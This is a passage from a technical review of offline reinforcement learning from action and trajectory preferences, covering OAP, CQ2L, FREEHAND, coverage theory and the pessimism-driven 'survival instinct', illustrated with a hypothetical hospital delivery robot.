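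In their abstract, Yang and colleagues report that OAP scored 29% higher on average than offline training alone, and 98% higher on AntMaze. OAP scored 20% higher overall than fine-tuning, and more than half of that improvement came from the two medium-sized mazes. In those mazes, TD3+BC reached the goal in about 1% of attempts and fine-tuning did no better, while OAP succeeded in 62% and 55%. In the two large mazes, OAP succeeded in only 0% and 9% of attempts.

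On two of the locomotion datasets that mix half-trained and expert behaviour, OAP did slightly worse than offline training without any questions. It scored 83.4 instead of 85.4 on HalfCheetah and 85.9 instead of 88.7 on Hopper. These losses are smaller than the variation between training runs. But fine-tuning raised the same two scores to 94.5 and 102.5, so higher scores were possible and the answers did not produce them.

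Without RankNet, OAP's locomotion average fell from 64.9 to 50.9, below the 56.4 of plain TD3+BC. On the Hopper dataset with varied training data, the policy scored 57.2 without any questions, but only 31.6 with 100,000 answers from a strong annotator and no RankNet. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to having too few questions, but too few answers should lead to a small gain, not a loss. Outdated targets may be part of the cause. When the annotator prefers a learned action, ã stores what the policy would have done at that moment. Without RankNet, the policy has to match these old actions in some states and the recorded actions in similar states nearby. No experiment tested this explanation.

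With RankNet, by contrast, the limited budget hardly mattered, because asking the annotator about every state raised the locomotion average only to 66.7. RankNet supplies at least 90% of the labels in a log of a million steps, so its accuracy matters more than the accuracy of any single answer from the annotator.

On the locomotion tasks, asking all the questions after offline training worked about as well as spacing them out, but on the harder tasks, AntMaze and pen twirling, it worked much worse. Yang and colleagues argue that a policy is easier to correct while it is still learning than after it has settled.

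They also examined how far each policy moved from the recorded actions on two tasks. OAP's policy moved furthest, and its largest departures usually had higher values than the recorded actions. Fine-tuning produced more departures that lowered the value. This fits the idea that the answers separate useful departures from harmful ones. However, measuring this requires a trusted value function. If that function was the annotator's own, OAP had an advantage because it had trained on the function's answers.

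### What the two propositions prove

Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which compares the expected return η of the original behaviour policy π_β with that of a revised policy π̃_β that takes the preferred action in each state. A user would deploy a third policy, which OAP moves towards π̃_β but the critic may move in another direction. Even a perfect proof about π̃_β would therefore not guarantee that the deployed policy improves.

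The first proposition assumes an annotator who knows Q\*, the value of an action if the best possible policy takes over afterwards:

η(π̃_β) − η(π_β) ≈ average over recorded states of [Q\*(s, π̃_β(s)) − Q\*(s, π_β(s))] ≥ 0

Here the average weights each state by its discounted number of visits, so the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1. The right-hand side cannot be negative, because the annotator always picks the action with the higher Q\*, but the approximation is the weak point of the argument.

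The proof measures how far each policy falls short of the best one by adding up what its actions lose in the states it visits. The original and revised policies may visit different states, but Yang and colleagues use the original policy's visits for both because, they say, the queries are few compared with the dataset. But RankNet relabels the rest of the dataset, so the revised policy can differ from the original in any state.

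Even one changed action can make the approximation fail. Suppose the hospital's operators always took the corridor at a junction, for a return of 5. The learned policy would cut through a ward instead. A perfect driver would get a return of 10 that way, so the annotator prefers the ward. But the revised policy drives badly inside the ward and gets stuck, for a return of 0. The operators never went into the ward, so the approximate formula counts only the junction and predicts an improvement of 10 − 5 = 5, when the return actually falls by 5.

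The error arises because Q\* measures an action's value under perfect behaviour afterwards. The lemma at the start of the proof would give an exact guarantee if the question were instead which action is better when the original operators take over afterwards. A policy that follows correct answers to that question in every state cannot do worse than the operators. A human annotator would need to know which question to answer, since the ward is the right choice if later behaviour is perfect but may be the wrong one if the operators take over. Other theory on action comparisons relies on explicit conditions about what the dataset covers.

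The second proposition allows for a faulty annotator, whose values differ from Q\* by at most α for the recorded actions and α̃ for the preferred ones. From the improvement that this annotator perceives, it subtracts

2(α̃ + α)ρ

where ρ is the largest discounted number of visits that the original policy makes to any single state. With γ = 0.99, the visits to all states add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the policy spreads them evenly over a million states, ρ is 0.0001. With α and α̃ both equal to 0.5, the error term is then only 0.0002. Yang and colleagues conclude that OAP tolerates faulty answers when the dataset is varied.

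The error term is this small only because the proof contains a mistake. The annotator can be wrong in every state, so the proof has to add up the errors across all of them. It replaces this sum with twice the largest single error, citing a lemma about the difference between two probability distributions. Errors in Q-values are not probabilities, and a million errors of size 1 add up to a million, not 2. Weighting each state's error by its visits gives a safe error term:

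(α̃ + α) / (1 − γ)

This equals 100 in the example, however many states the dataset contains. The perceived improvement also adds up over 100 discounted visits. The corrected bound therefore guarantees an improvement only if the preferred actions look better than the recorded ones by more than α̃ + α on average, counting the difference as zero wherever the recorded action is preferred. This condition is demanding, but it describes the worst case, and many errors in the annotator's values would not change which action it prefers.

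The evidence that OAP tolerates weak annotators must therefore come from experiments. Yang and colleagues replaced the expert annotator with the Q-functions of less capable policies on two Hopper datasets. OAP improved the policy more than online fine-tuning did, even when the annotator's own policy scored below 50. But of the locomotion datasets, these were the two on which OAP had gained most with a good annotator. A policy's score also doesn't reliably show how accurately its Q-function annotates, because a Q-function can rank most pairs of actions correctly even if its policy often falls over.

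### When the preferred action is far from the data

OAP changes the policy's target and leaves the critic's training unchanged. CQL changes the critic, so combining the two means putting preferred actions into the value estimates, which can go wrong even if every preference answer is correct.

CQL's penalty raises the Q-values of recorded actions, so replacing these with preferred actions raises the preferred actions' Q-values instead. Suppose the annotator rightly prefers the dock to the corridor. The logs contain no trip that could be used to correct the dock's Q-value, so if the penalty raises it from 9 to 14, the error spreads back to the Q-values of the actions that lead to the junction. The annotator's preference justifies ranking the dock above the corridor, but it doesn't justify a value of 14.

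Conservative Query Q-Learning (CQ2L), a method from July 2026, addresses this problem, which its designers call query shift. When they applied OAP to CQL without further changes, performance dropped substantially. CQ2L filters the questions and adds a penalty that adapts to each action.

The filter uses a Morse network, which learns from the dataset to give a score near 1 to familiar combinations of state and action and a lower score to unfamiliar ones. Before training the policy, CQ2L computes the mean score μ over the dataset and its standard deviation σ. It then considers only learned actions that score above

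μ − nσ

where n sets how cautious the filter is. Among these, it asks about the ones furthest from the recorded action, as OAP does. For example, if the mean is 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.1 and n is 2, the threshold is 0.7. Suppose the learned action is 1.4 away from the recorded one in one state and has a Morse score of 0.2, while in another state the distance is 0.8 and the score is 0.75. OAP would ask about the first state before the second. CQ2L skips the first, keeps the recorded action as its target, and asks about the second.

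The critic then minimises

α(s, a) · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, ã)] + ½ · (Q(s, a) − target)²

In the first term, *a* is the current policy's action, and in the second it is the recorded action. The first term lowers the value of the policy's action and raises the value of the preferred action. Its strength α(s, a) is close to zero when the policy's action is familiar, so ordinary Bellman updates determine the value, and it grows as the action becomes less familiar. This also makes old answers less harmful, because if the policy has since found a better action close to the data, the term pulls it only weakly towards an outdated ã.

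The filter also keeps CQ2L from querying the annotator about the dock if that route looks nothing like the logged trips, even if it is the best one. The annotator can therefore extend the range of trusted actions slightly beyond the logs, but can't point the policy to actions very different from the logged ones.

### How much the questions add

CQ2L asked 90,000 questions per task and averaged 91.4 on nine locomotion datasets and 75.8 on AntMaze. Its designers compare it with OAP and with several algorithms that had 250,000 steps of online fine-tuning. A better indication of what the questions add comes from an earlier method by the same research group that asks none. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, also modify CQL so that the strength of the penalty varies from state to state. They apply the penalty selectively, to favour the better recorded actions.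 The table includes their method and two other offline algorithms, CPI and SPOT:

| Method | Extra information during training | Locomotion (9) | AntMaze (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | None | 79.1 | 49.0 |
| CPI | None | 89.9 | 69.3 |
| CQL as modified by Luo and colleagues | None | 90.2 | 67.8 |
| CQL, fine-tuned | 250,000 online steps | 82.4 | 67.6 |
| SPOT, fine-tuned | 250,000 online steps | 88.1 | 76.4 |
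| OAP | 100,000 answers | 82.3 | 48.6 |
| CQ2L | 90,000 answers | 91.4 | 75.8 |

CQ2L gains 12 points over CQL on the locomotion tasks, but the method without questions gains 11, so an adaptive penalty can produce most of this improvement by itself. In AntMaze, CQ2L leads the method without questions by 8 points. All of that lead comes from the two large mazes, where CQ2L scored 65 and 73, compared with 53 and 36. The annotator may well be more useful in these mazes, where a reward arrives only at the end of a long route. However, the two methods also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled test of the questions. CQ2L's component tests, run on four tasks, examined the filter and the adaptive penalty but not the questions. The filter made little difference on the locomotion tasks but helped in the mazes.

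CQ2L's large lead over OAP is harder to interpret. OAP's code is not public, so the CQ2L paper takes OAP's scores from the original paper. Those AntMaze scores come from version 0 of the datasets, while CQ2L used version 2. The two methods also build on different algorithms. Plain CQL scores 49 on AntMaze without any queries, about the same as OAP with 100,000 answers, so much of CQ2L's lead may come from its better starting point.

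*Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2024) uses action preferences without any annotator. Its policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. For each recorded state, a model that imitates the logs proposes ten actions, and the learner's own critic usually picks the one with the highest Q-value. The critic then labels either this action or the recorded one as better, and the policy trains on these labels with a loss similar to direct preference optimisation. Because the critic may be wrong, the loss assumes that a fixed share of the labels is reversed.

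Zhang and colleagues' method averaged 79.7 on AntMaze, higher than CQ2L. The best comparable diffusion policy, which used weighted imitation instead of preferences, scored 73.4. On the locomotion tasks, Zhang and colleagues' method averaged 78.5, well below CQ2L. Its critic learned only from the same dataset, so the critic's labels contained no outside knowledge. The AntMaze result therefore shows that a method can score well there without outside judgement, so a method's score alone can't establish that its annotator supplied something the logs lacked.

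### A trained policy in place of a person

The main objection to OAP and CQ2L as methods for learning from human feedback is that neither study used human annotators. Both used the Q-function of a stronger trained policy instead. Yang and colleagues trained their annotators for the locomotion and pen tasks with three million steps in the simulator. For AntMaze, where purely online training fails, they used a million steps of offline training and another million online. CQ2L's annotator also came from a policy that had interacted with the environment.

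This weakens the comparison with fine-tuning. The fine-tuned policies interacted with the environment for 100,000 steps. OAP's policies didn't interact with it at all, but their annotators had done so for at least ten times as many steps. It would be fairer to say that OAP transfers the results of past interaction from one policy to another.

A user who owned such an annotator could deploy its policy directly. On the Hopper dataset from a half-trained policy, OAP raised the score from 55.8 to 82.0, but the annotator's own policy scored 110. Yang and colleagues reply that expert models are often proprietary, so outsiders may be able to query but not copy them. Even then, outsiders could repeatedly ask the model to compare actions in the same state, gradually find the one it rates highest, and train the new policy to imitate it. Their experiments do not show whether OAP would make better use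 of the same number of queries than this approach.

OAP describes 100,000 questions as usually manageable, which may be true if a program answers them. A person taking five seconds per question would need about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks, for a single dataset. CQ2L's 90,000 questions would take 125 hours at the same rate. The person would also have to answer OAP's questions during training, in ten rounds of about 14 hours each, because the questions depend on what the policy has just learned.

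A person can realistically answer an easy question in five seconds. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) taught a simulated four-legged robot to navigate by giving 500 answers themselves in less than 40 minutes, or just under five seconds each. They saw the direction the robot was about to move and said whether it was right or should turn clockwise or anticlockwise. A separate controller moved the joints. The policy then guided a real robot through several obstacle courses with few collisions.

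These 500 answers were enough because they only guided exploration. The robot still learned online from rewards in a simulator, which an offline learner can't do. Like OAP, the method trained a network to stand in for the annotator. In one test, a navigation policy succeeded in 68% of attempts in an unfamiliar building layout. When the network could change the robot's direction by any amount, success fell to 61% and collisions rose from 4% to 21%. A route-planning program that could make the same changes raised success to 93%. Schiavi and colleagues conclude that their method suits small adjustments. RankNet may be similarly unreliable in states unlike those in the questions, and could mislabel far more steps there than a tired annotator would.

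### Which actions people can compare

In most D4RL tasks, the questions would be much harder to answer than those about direction. An action in the locomotion tasks is a list of torques, one for each joint, which the robot applies for a fraction of a second. A person looking at a leg in mid-stride couldn't tell whether (0.2, −0.7, 0.4) is better than (0.5, −0.1, −0.9). The lists are even longer for the simulated hand.

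A simulator could show what each action leads to, but the two results would look almost the same after a single step. A longer clip requires some policy to control the robot after the first step, and if that policy is clumsy, the robot may fall even after a good torque. With longer clips, the annotator would also be comparing segments again, and the credit problem would return.

People can answer questions about actions they can name. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, asked 22 people such questions while a simulated car drove along a busy motorway. The car could move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. It had already learned to drive for many kinds of passenger, with different preferences about speed, lanes and distance from other cars, so the answers only had to show which kind it was carrying.

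The car picks the question whose answer is expected to improve its next decision most, and asks it if the expected improvement exceeds a set threshold. Suppose the car is behind a slow vehicle and its passenger is equally likely to be impatient or cautious. For an impatient passenger, overtaking is worth 10 and slowing down 4. For a cautious one, overtaking is worth 0 and slowing down 8. Without asking, the car should slow down, because that is worth 6 on average and overtaking only 5. With a reliable answer, it could overtake for an impatient passenger and slow down for a cautious one, which is worth 9 on average, so the question is worth 3. If both kinds of passenger preferred slowing down, the question would be worth nothing.

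Myers and colleagues allow for unreliable answers by using a Bradley–Terry model with Q-values as the scores. But their printed formula takes the best action for each possible passenger before averaging, which would give every question a value of zero. Their experiments presumably used the standard calculation described above.

Each participant answered questions over five drives with this value-based method, five with questions timed to when the car was uncertain about the value of its best action, and five with questions at random times. The value-based method needed about eight questions on average, slightly fewer than the other two. Among participants who cared more about speed than about lanes, it kept the car's average speed within 8% of what they wanted, compared with 15% for the uncertainty method and 11% for random timing. On a seven-point scale, participants' agreement that the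 car drove as they wanted averaged 5.4 for the value-based method, 4.7 for the uncertainty method and 4.3 for random timing. The value-based method did significantly better than random timing on every rating, but clearly better than the uncertainty method only on whether the questions came at important moments.

The study shows that people can answer a few questions about named actions well enough for a car to adapt to them, but not that they can teach a policy to drive, which would be closer to what OAP requires. Eight answers were enough because the car already had a suitable way of driving for each likely passenger. The participants also only chose between two options, unlike an expert who takes over a deployed robot. For a test with a robot arm, Myers and colleagues used a simulated expert. They acknowledge that people may find it hard to compare actions when a robot has many joints,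 and suggest showing both actions in a simulator.

People may judge two options differently from a Q-function even when they find the comparison easy. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which five volunteers compared segments of robot behaviour. The interface showed each segment's total reward to help with close cases. In one kind of comparison, most volunteers still preferred the segment with the lower total, because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The paper treats this as a reason to ask people at all. In OAP, human answers could therefore differ from Q\* in a consistent direction, and RankNet would learn that difference and apply it to the whole dataset. The tests with weaker policies as annotators do not cover this case, because those policies had all trained on the benchmark's own reward.

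The hospital robot could avoid the problem with torques if people compared routes or directions and a separate controller drove the wheels. OAP's formula would work unchanged for steering angles, but not for a choice between "corridor" and "loading dock", because it uses the squared distance between two actions and names have no such distance. The designer would have to replace that distance with a term that rewards the policy for giving the preferred option a high probability. OAP's experiments all use continuous actions, so they did not test such a version.

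## What the dataset must cover, and when reward labels barely matter

A guarantee for an offline method has to state what the logs must contain. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that when people compare whole trajectories, logs that include every good step may still not be enough. It also proves that its algorithm, FREEHAND, finds a good policy when the logs cover the right trajectories.

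### Planning for the worst plausible reward

FREEHAND has three steps:

1. Find the reward function that makes the annotator's answers most probable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the one with the lowest logistic loss.
2. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the best one.
3. For each policy, work out its lead over a set of reference trips under every reward function that remains. Choose the policy whose smallest lead is largest.

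In symbols, the third step solves

max over π of min over plausible r of [J(π; r) − average of r over the reference trips]

where J(π; r) is the return that policy π can expect under r. The reward function scores a whole trip, and the score need not be a sum of step rewards.

Suppose annotators compared trips by lift with trips by corridor 100 times and preferred the lift 73 times. The best-fitting reward lead for the lift is about 1. With ζ = 2, any lead from about 0.56 to 1.46 remains plausible. Nobody compared a trip through the loading dock, so its reward could be anywhere in the allowed range, say 0 to 10. Relative to the corridor trips, the smallest plausible lead is 0.56 for the lift, 0 for the corridor and about −9.4 for the dock, so FREEHAND chooses the lift.

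The reference trips are necessary because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, not their overall level. They also guarantee that the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference trips if the true reward function is among the plausible ones. This is because a policy that reproduces the reference trips has a lead of 0 under every reward function, so the chosen policy's smallest lead is at least 0. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using logged trips as the reference.

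### Covering trips and covering steps

The main theorem compares the chosen policy with any target policy, such as the best one. With high probability, the shortfall is at most

C · κ · √(c · log(M/δ) / N)

N is the number of comparisons, c is a constant, M measures how many reward functions are under consideration, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. This version assumes the designer knows the effects of every action. A second version estimates those effects from the logs and adds a term for the estimation errors.

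The factor κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the preference curve. It is about 5 if the returns of two trips can differ by at most 1, and about 150 if they can differ by up to 5. That increase in κ raises the number of comparisons needed for the same bound about 870-fold. When one trip is far better than another, nearly everyone prefers it, so the answers reveal little about the size of the difference.

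C is the coverage coefficient. For any candidate reward function and any two trips, let *e* be the true difference between their rewards minus the difference that the candidate predicts. C is the largest value, over all candidates, of

(average *e* between the target policy's trips and the reference trips) / (root-mean-square *e* between the compared trips in the dataset)

or 0 if this is negative. A small C means that a reward function cannot fit the recorded comparisons well and still be far wrong about the target policy.

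Suppose the robot passes two junctions and takes either the corridor or the ward at each. The true reward is 1 for each corridor, so the best policy takes the corridor twice. The hospital might have either of two datasets, and in each one the reference trips are the logged trips:

| Dataset | Recorded trips | Corridor's share at each junction | C for sums of step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | All four combinations, 25% each | 50% | 1 |
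| Alternating | Corridor then ward 50%, ward then corridor 50% | 50% | Infinite |

A candidate that wrongly gives the reward of 1 to the ward instead of the corridor has an average error of 2 about the best policy in both datasets. On the coin-flip data, its root-mean-square error is also 2, so the ratio is 1, the highest for any sum of step rewards. On the alternating data, every trip contains one corridor and one ward, so every trip has a return of 1 under both reward functions. The candidate therefore makes no error on the recorded pairs, and the ratio is infinite. More comparisons of such trips would not reveal whether people prefer corridors or wards. Averaged over the two possibilities, any policy earns 1, while the best policy for each would earn 2.

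The alternating dataset is a small version of the one in Zhan and colleagues' lower bound. Every action appears in half of the trips at each junction, so the steps are well covered. They prove that such step coverage cannot guarantee a good policy, whatever the algorithm or number of comparisons, even if the true reward is a sum of step rewards. A second lower bound shows that when whole trips are covered, the number of comparisons must still grow roughly in proportion to how much rarer the best policy's trips are in the data than under that policy. Sim-OPRL avoids the coverage factor for rewards by collecting comparisons of simulated trips.

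### Comparing actions instead of trips

Comparisons of actions solve the problem with the alternating dataset because the annotator says directly whether the corridor or the ward is better at a junction, which the comparisons of trips did not show.

Zhan and colleagues' algorithm for this case is simpler than FREEHAND and needs no worst-case search or model of where actions lead. For each step of the trip, it fits an advantage function to the answers by maximum likelihood, then takes the action with the highest estimated advantage.

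The coverage requirement now applies to pairs of state-action pairs, meaning two actions in the same state. The coefficient is at most the product of three factors:

- how many times more often the best policy visits a state than the questions do
- how many times more often the best policy takes an action there than the questions include it as the first option
- 1 / (number of actions × probability of the rarest second option).

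Each factor takes its worst value over all steps and states. If the best policy visits some states twice as often as they appear in the questions, its action is the first option 10% of the time, and the second option is equally likely to be any action, the coefficient is at most 2 × 10 × 1 = 20. The ratios do not multiply across steps, as they can for whole trips. The second option can be the dock even if no logged trip went there, because the annotator only has to judge it.

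The number of answers also depends on how often the best action is nearly tied with another. The proof assumes that, along the best policy's trips, an inferior action comes within α of the best one with probability at most (α/α₀)^β. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to

(1/N)^(β/(β+2))

With β = 1, near ties are fairly common and halving the shortfall takes eight times as many answers. If the best action always leads by some fixed gap, β is infinite and halving the shortfall takes only twice as many.

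κ can also be much smaller for comparisons of actions, because it depends on how much a single wrong action can lower the return instead of on the range of whole returns. If the returns of two 100-step trips can differ by 100, κ for comparisons of trips is more than 10⁴³. If one wrong action lowers the return by at most 2, κ for comparisons of actions is about 10.

In exchange, the theorem makes the strong assumption, like OAP's first proposition, that people judge actions by Q\*, the return if the best possible policy takes over. It does allow mistakes that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Zhan and colleagues' coverage condition also closes a gap in OAP's argument. If the best policy goes through the ward, the questions must also cover states inside the ward, whereas OAP's questions covered only recorded states. However, their bound grows with the number of actions, so it gives no guarantee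 for continuous actions such as joint torques.

### When covering the steps is enough

A result from June 2026 is more encouraging about comparisons of trips. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, first suppose that each logged trip has a single label, a number whose average equals the trip's return. Their algorithm, OPAC, looks for step rewards and Q-values that fit the logs but rate the current policy poorly compared with the recorded behaviour. It then improves the policy against those values and repeats. The shortfall is at most of the order of

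H²√(C/n)

H is the number of steps in a trip, n is the number of trips, and C is the step coverage. C is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of how often the best policy reaches that state and takes that action at that step to how often the behaviour policy does.

Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can do better than H²/√n in general, even when C is at most 2. In their hard case, every action has a known effect and there are only two actions per step, so the difficulty comes entirely from having one label for H rewards. They estimate that learning from one label per trip takes about H times as many trips as learning from a reward at every step, or about 100 times as many for trips of 100 steps. When people compare pairs of trips instead of labelling each one, the bound keeps the same leading term, multiplied by a constant that depends on the preference model.

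This result is compatible with Zhan and colleagues' proof that step coverage is not enough, because Ren and Xie make two further assumptions, one about the reward and one about the data.

They assume that the return is a sum of step rewards, which greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. Suppose the robot passes 20 junctions and an operator flips a coin at each. Any particular route then appears about once in a million trips. If the reward could be any function of the whole trip, Zhan and colleagues' coefficient would be about 724. If the reward must be a sum of step rewards, the coefficient is about 3.2, because every trip provides evidence about all 20 junctions and the dataset doesn't need to include the best route. The required number of comparisons grows with the square of the coefficient, so the assumption cuts that number by a factor of about 50,000.

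Ren and Xie also show that if a trip's label is not the sum of its step rewards, any offline learner may need a number of trips that grows as 2^H, even if C is at most 2. This can happen when a trip counts as a success only if every step succeeds. In that case, with 20 steps, the learner needs at least 262,144 labelled trips to bring the expected shortfall below 1/8. People may well judge in this way. For example, an annotator who rejects every trip on which the robot frightens someone, however good the rest of it was, is not adding up step rewards.

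The reward in the alternating dataset was also a sum of step rewards, so that assumption cannot be the whole explanation. The other assumption is that a single behaviour policy, which chooses based only on the current state, produced all the trips. Such a policy cannot alternate, because its choice at the second junction cannot depend on its choice at the first. If the state included the earlier choice, the policy could alternate, but then the logs would contain no example of taking the corridor at the second junction after taking one at the first, and C would be infinite.

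Real logs easily break this assumption. If one driver always takes the corridor and then the ward, and another always does the reverse, their combined logs are the alternating dataset. D4RL's medium-replay datasets also come from many policies.

The constant in the preference bound can also be very large. It is about √(1 + 1/α), where α is γ²/2 times the smallest possible value of p(1 − p), p is the probability that the annotator prefers one trip to the other, and γ sets how consistent the answers are. For 20 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is about 64 if γ is 0.05 and about 31,000 if γ is 1. Ren and Xie treat the preference model as fixed, but if γ stays the same, the constant grows exponentially as trips get longer, and so does Zhan and colleagues' κ.

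### Pessimism that a computer can carry out

The third step of FREEHAND is usually too hard to compute, because it requires a search through all plausible reward functions for every policy. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed margin with a penalty:

max over π, min over r of [J(π; r) − average of r over the reference trips − β · log-likelihood of the answers under r]

Two networks then train against each other. The policy network is trained to increase its lead over the reference trips, and the reward network is trained to reduce that lead, with a penalty for contradicting the answers. In the lift example with β = 0.1, the reward network would lower the lift's lead from 1 to about 0.53. It could lower the dock's reward to 0 without any penalty, because no answer mentions the dock. This version still requires running the current policy to see what trips it produces, so a hospital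 would need an accurate simulator or a learned transition model.

Kang and Oh's APPO (adversarial preference-based policy optimisation, 2025) turns the same idea into a practical offline method. It treats training as a game between the policy and an opposing model, so it does not need to construct the set of plausible reward functions. Its guarantee still depends on how well the data cover whole trajectories.

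PRC (preference-based reinforcement learning with constrained actions) uses a simpler form of pessimism. It learns a reward function in the usual way, then lets the policy choose only actions that the dataset supports in each state. This rules out the dock, whatever reward the network predicts for it.

However, a constraint on individual actions does not help with the alternating dataset, where both actions are common at both junctions. The policy could take the corridor twice or the ward twice, depending on the reward network's arbitrary estimates. FREEHAND would avoid both routes because either could turn out 1 point worse than the logged trips. It would choose trips that do as well as the logged ones under both reward functions.

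### Training on rewards that contain no information

All these methods keep the policy close to the logs in some way. If the logs already contain good behaviour, this alone could produce a high score, whatever people answered. Shin and colleagues tested this by replacing every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and training policies as usual. They tried four offline algorithms and tabulated the results for advantage-weighted regression on 17 tasks, with three training runs each. The table shows returns for eight of the tasks, on each task's own scale:

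| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| Flow-Merge | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |

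Shin and colleagues measured how much the score fell without the true reward, as a share of the gap between the true reward's score and the worst alternative's. On 12 of the 17 tasks, the loss was below their threshold of 20%. They kept the other five for their experiments on choosing questions.

One reason is that advantage-weighted regression becomes plain imitation when every reward is zero. No recorded action then turns out better than any other, so they all get the same weight.

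The similar scores on the HalfCheetah expert data do not show that rewards are unimportant, because the algorithm did badly with every reward. A return of 468 there is a D4RL score of only 6, while the policy trained on medium data scored 35. This result therefore does not support Shin and colleagues' claim that uninformative rewards often lead to expert performance on expert data.

The random HalfCheetah data, one of the five tasks Shin and colleagues kept, has the opposite problem. Training with the true reward gave a D4RL score of only 2.3, and training with a reward of zero gave 1.9. On this task, they found that choosing questions by disagreement between reward networks beat choosing them at random by 18 points on their own scale, which is about 0.4 points on D4RL's.

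### The survival instinct

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found many policies that did better than the recorded behaviour after training on a false reward. Imitation cannot explain these results. They trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Besides the true reward, they used three false rewards: zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They repeated each D4RL experiment with ten random seeds and tested each policy over 50 episodes.

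Two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. On several Hopper and Walker2d datasets, both generally produced good policies from the false rewards. Some of ATAC's Hopper policies outperformed those trained on the true reward.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a side effect of pessimism that they call a "survival instinct". A pessimistic algorithm assigns very low values to anything outside the data, so it favours policies that stay within the data for a long time. In the Hopper logs, a recording ends when the robot falls, so a policy has to keep the robot upright to stay within the data.

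For example, suppose all rewards are zero, γ is 0.9, and the algorithm assigns a value of −10 to states outside the data. A path that ends in a fall after 3 steps is worth 0.9³ × (−10) = −7.3. A path that lasts 30 steps is worth −0.4, so the algorithm prefers the longer path without any information about the task.

With reversed rewards, the algorithm has to be more pessimistic. If each upright step has a reward of −1, staying upright forever is worth −10. If states outside the data have a value of −10, falling after 3 steps is worth −2.71 + 0.729 × (−10), which is also −10. If they have a value of −20, falling is worth −17.3 and the policy stays upright.

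Data preparation also matters. When Li and colleagues trained on false rewards, they removed the final transitions that mark a fall in the Hopper and Walker2d data. If they had kept those transitions, training on reversed rewards could have favored falling, because a fall ends the episode and prevents further penalties.

Staying within the data is useful only if policies that do so also do well on the real task, a property Li and colleagues call positive bias. They prove that, with such data, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy from any reward in a given class, even if the class does not include the true one. Expert data, for example, have this bias because the only way to stay within them is to act like the expert. Other datasets have it because longer recordings tend to show better behaviour, which Li and colleagues call length bias.

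The D4RL results mostly followed this pattern:

- In Hopper's random and medium data and Walker2d's medium data, longer recordings had clearly higher returns, and the false rewards often worked well.
- In the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, which many different policies produced, false rewards generally led to worse policies than the true reward.
- Every HalfCheetah recording lasts 1,000 steps, so there is no length bias. Outside the expert data, false rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

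The algorithm also mattered. IQL and CQL were less reliable than ATAC and PSPI when trained with false rewards, and IQL was more robust than CQL.

For each Meta-World task, Li and colleagues recorded 10 runs of a scripted controller and 100 runs with added noise. Trained on false rewards, ATAC and PSPI usually succeeded at least as often as plain imitation. But imitation was already strong, and on many tasks it beat policies trained on the true reward.

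These logs treated success as lasting forever, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps, so staying within the data meant reaching the goal. If a hospital's logs stopped when the robot handed over its parcel, a pessimistic algorithm might treat delivery as leaving the data and avoid it. It could learn to wander instead, because lost robots produce long recordings. Li and colleagues warn that a dataset's bias can also work against what the user wants, and that even the correct reward may not be enough to overcome it.

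The same effect can be useful for safety. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe transition from the datasets of a safety benchmark and ran ATAC and PSPI on what remained. The two methods performed about as well as the best specialised method for each task, and safety violations were generally low except in one group of tasks. A hospital could similarly ask people to mark unsafe moments in its logs, then delete them. But this only helps if the remaining data still cover a complete safe route.

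Varied logs can cover better policies than the ones that produced them, as FREEHAND's guarantee requires. But they also let more policies stay within the data, many of them bad, so the learned reward has to be accurate enough to tell the good ones from the bad.

### Which tasks can show that preferences taught anything

Li and colleagues recommend training each algorithm on false rewards as well as the true one. They measure a dataset's positive bias as

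expert return / (expert return − lowest return with a false reward)

If the expert scores 100 and a policy trained on the worst false reward scores 80, the bias is 5. If that policy scores 20, the bias is 1.25. When the bias is high, a good score on that dataset is little evidence that the reward is correct. With ATAC, the bias was infinite on the Hopper and Walker2d expert datasets, because the policy trained on the worst false reward still matched or exceeded the estimated best return.

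By this standard, the medium Hopper and Walker2d datasets and the expert datasets are poor tests of preference learning. The pen-twirling data are also doubtful, because the recorded behaviour already scores well. Maze2D and Flow-Merge are better tests, because uninformative rewards did badly there. In the pilot study on Maze2D-Medium, policies trained on people's answers scored far higher than the one trained on a reward of zero, so the policies clearly learned from those answers. The kitchen task that Shin and colleagues kept is harder to judge, because they report a score of 0.3 for both the true reward and a reward of zero.

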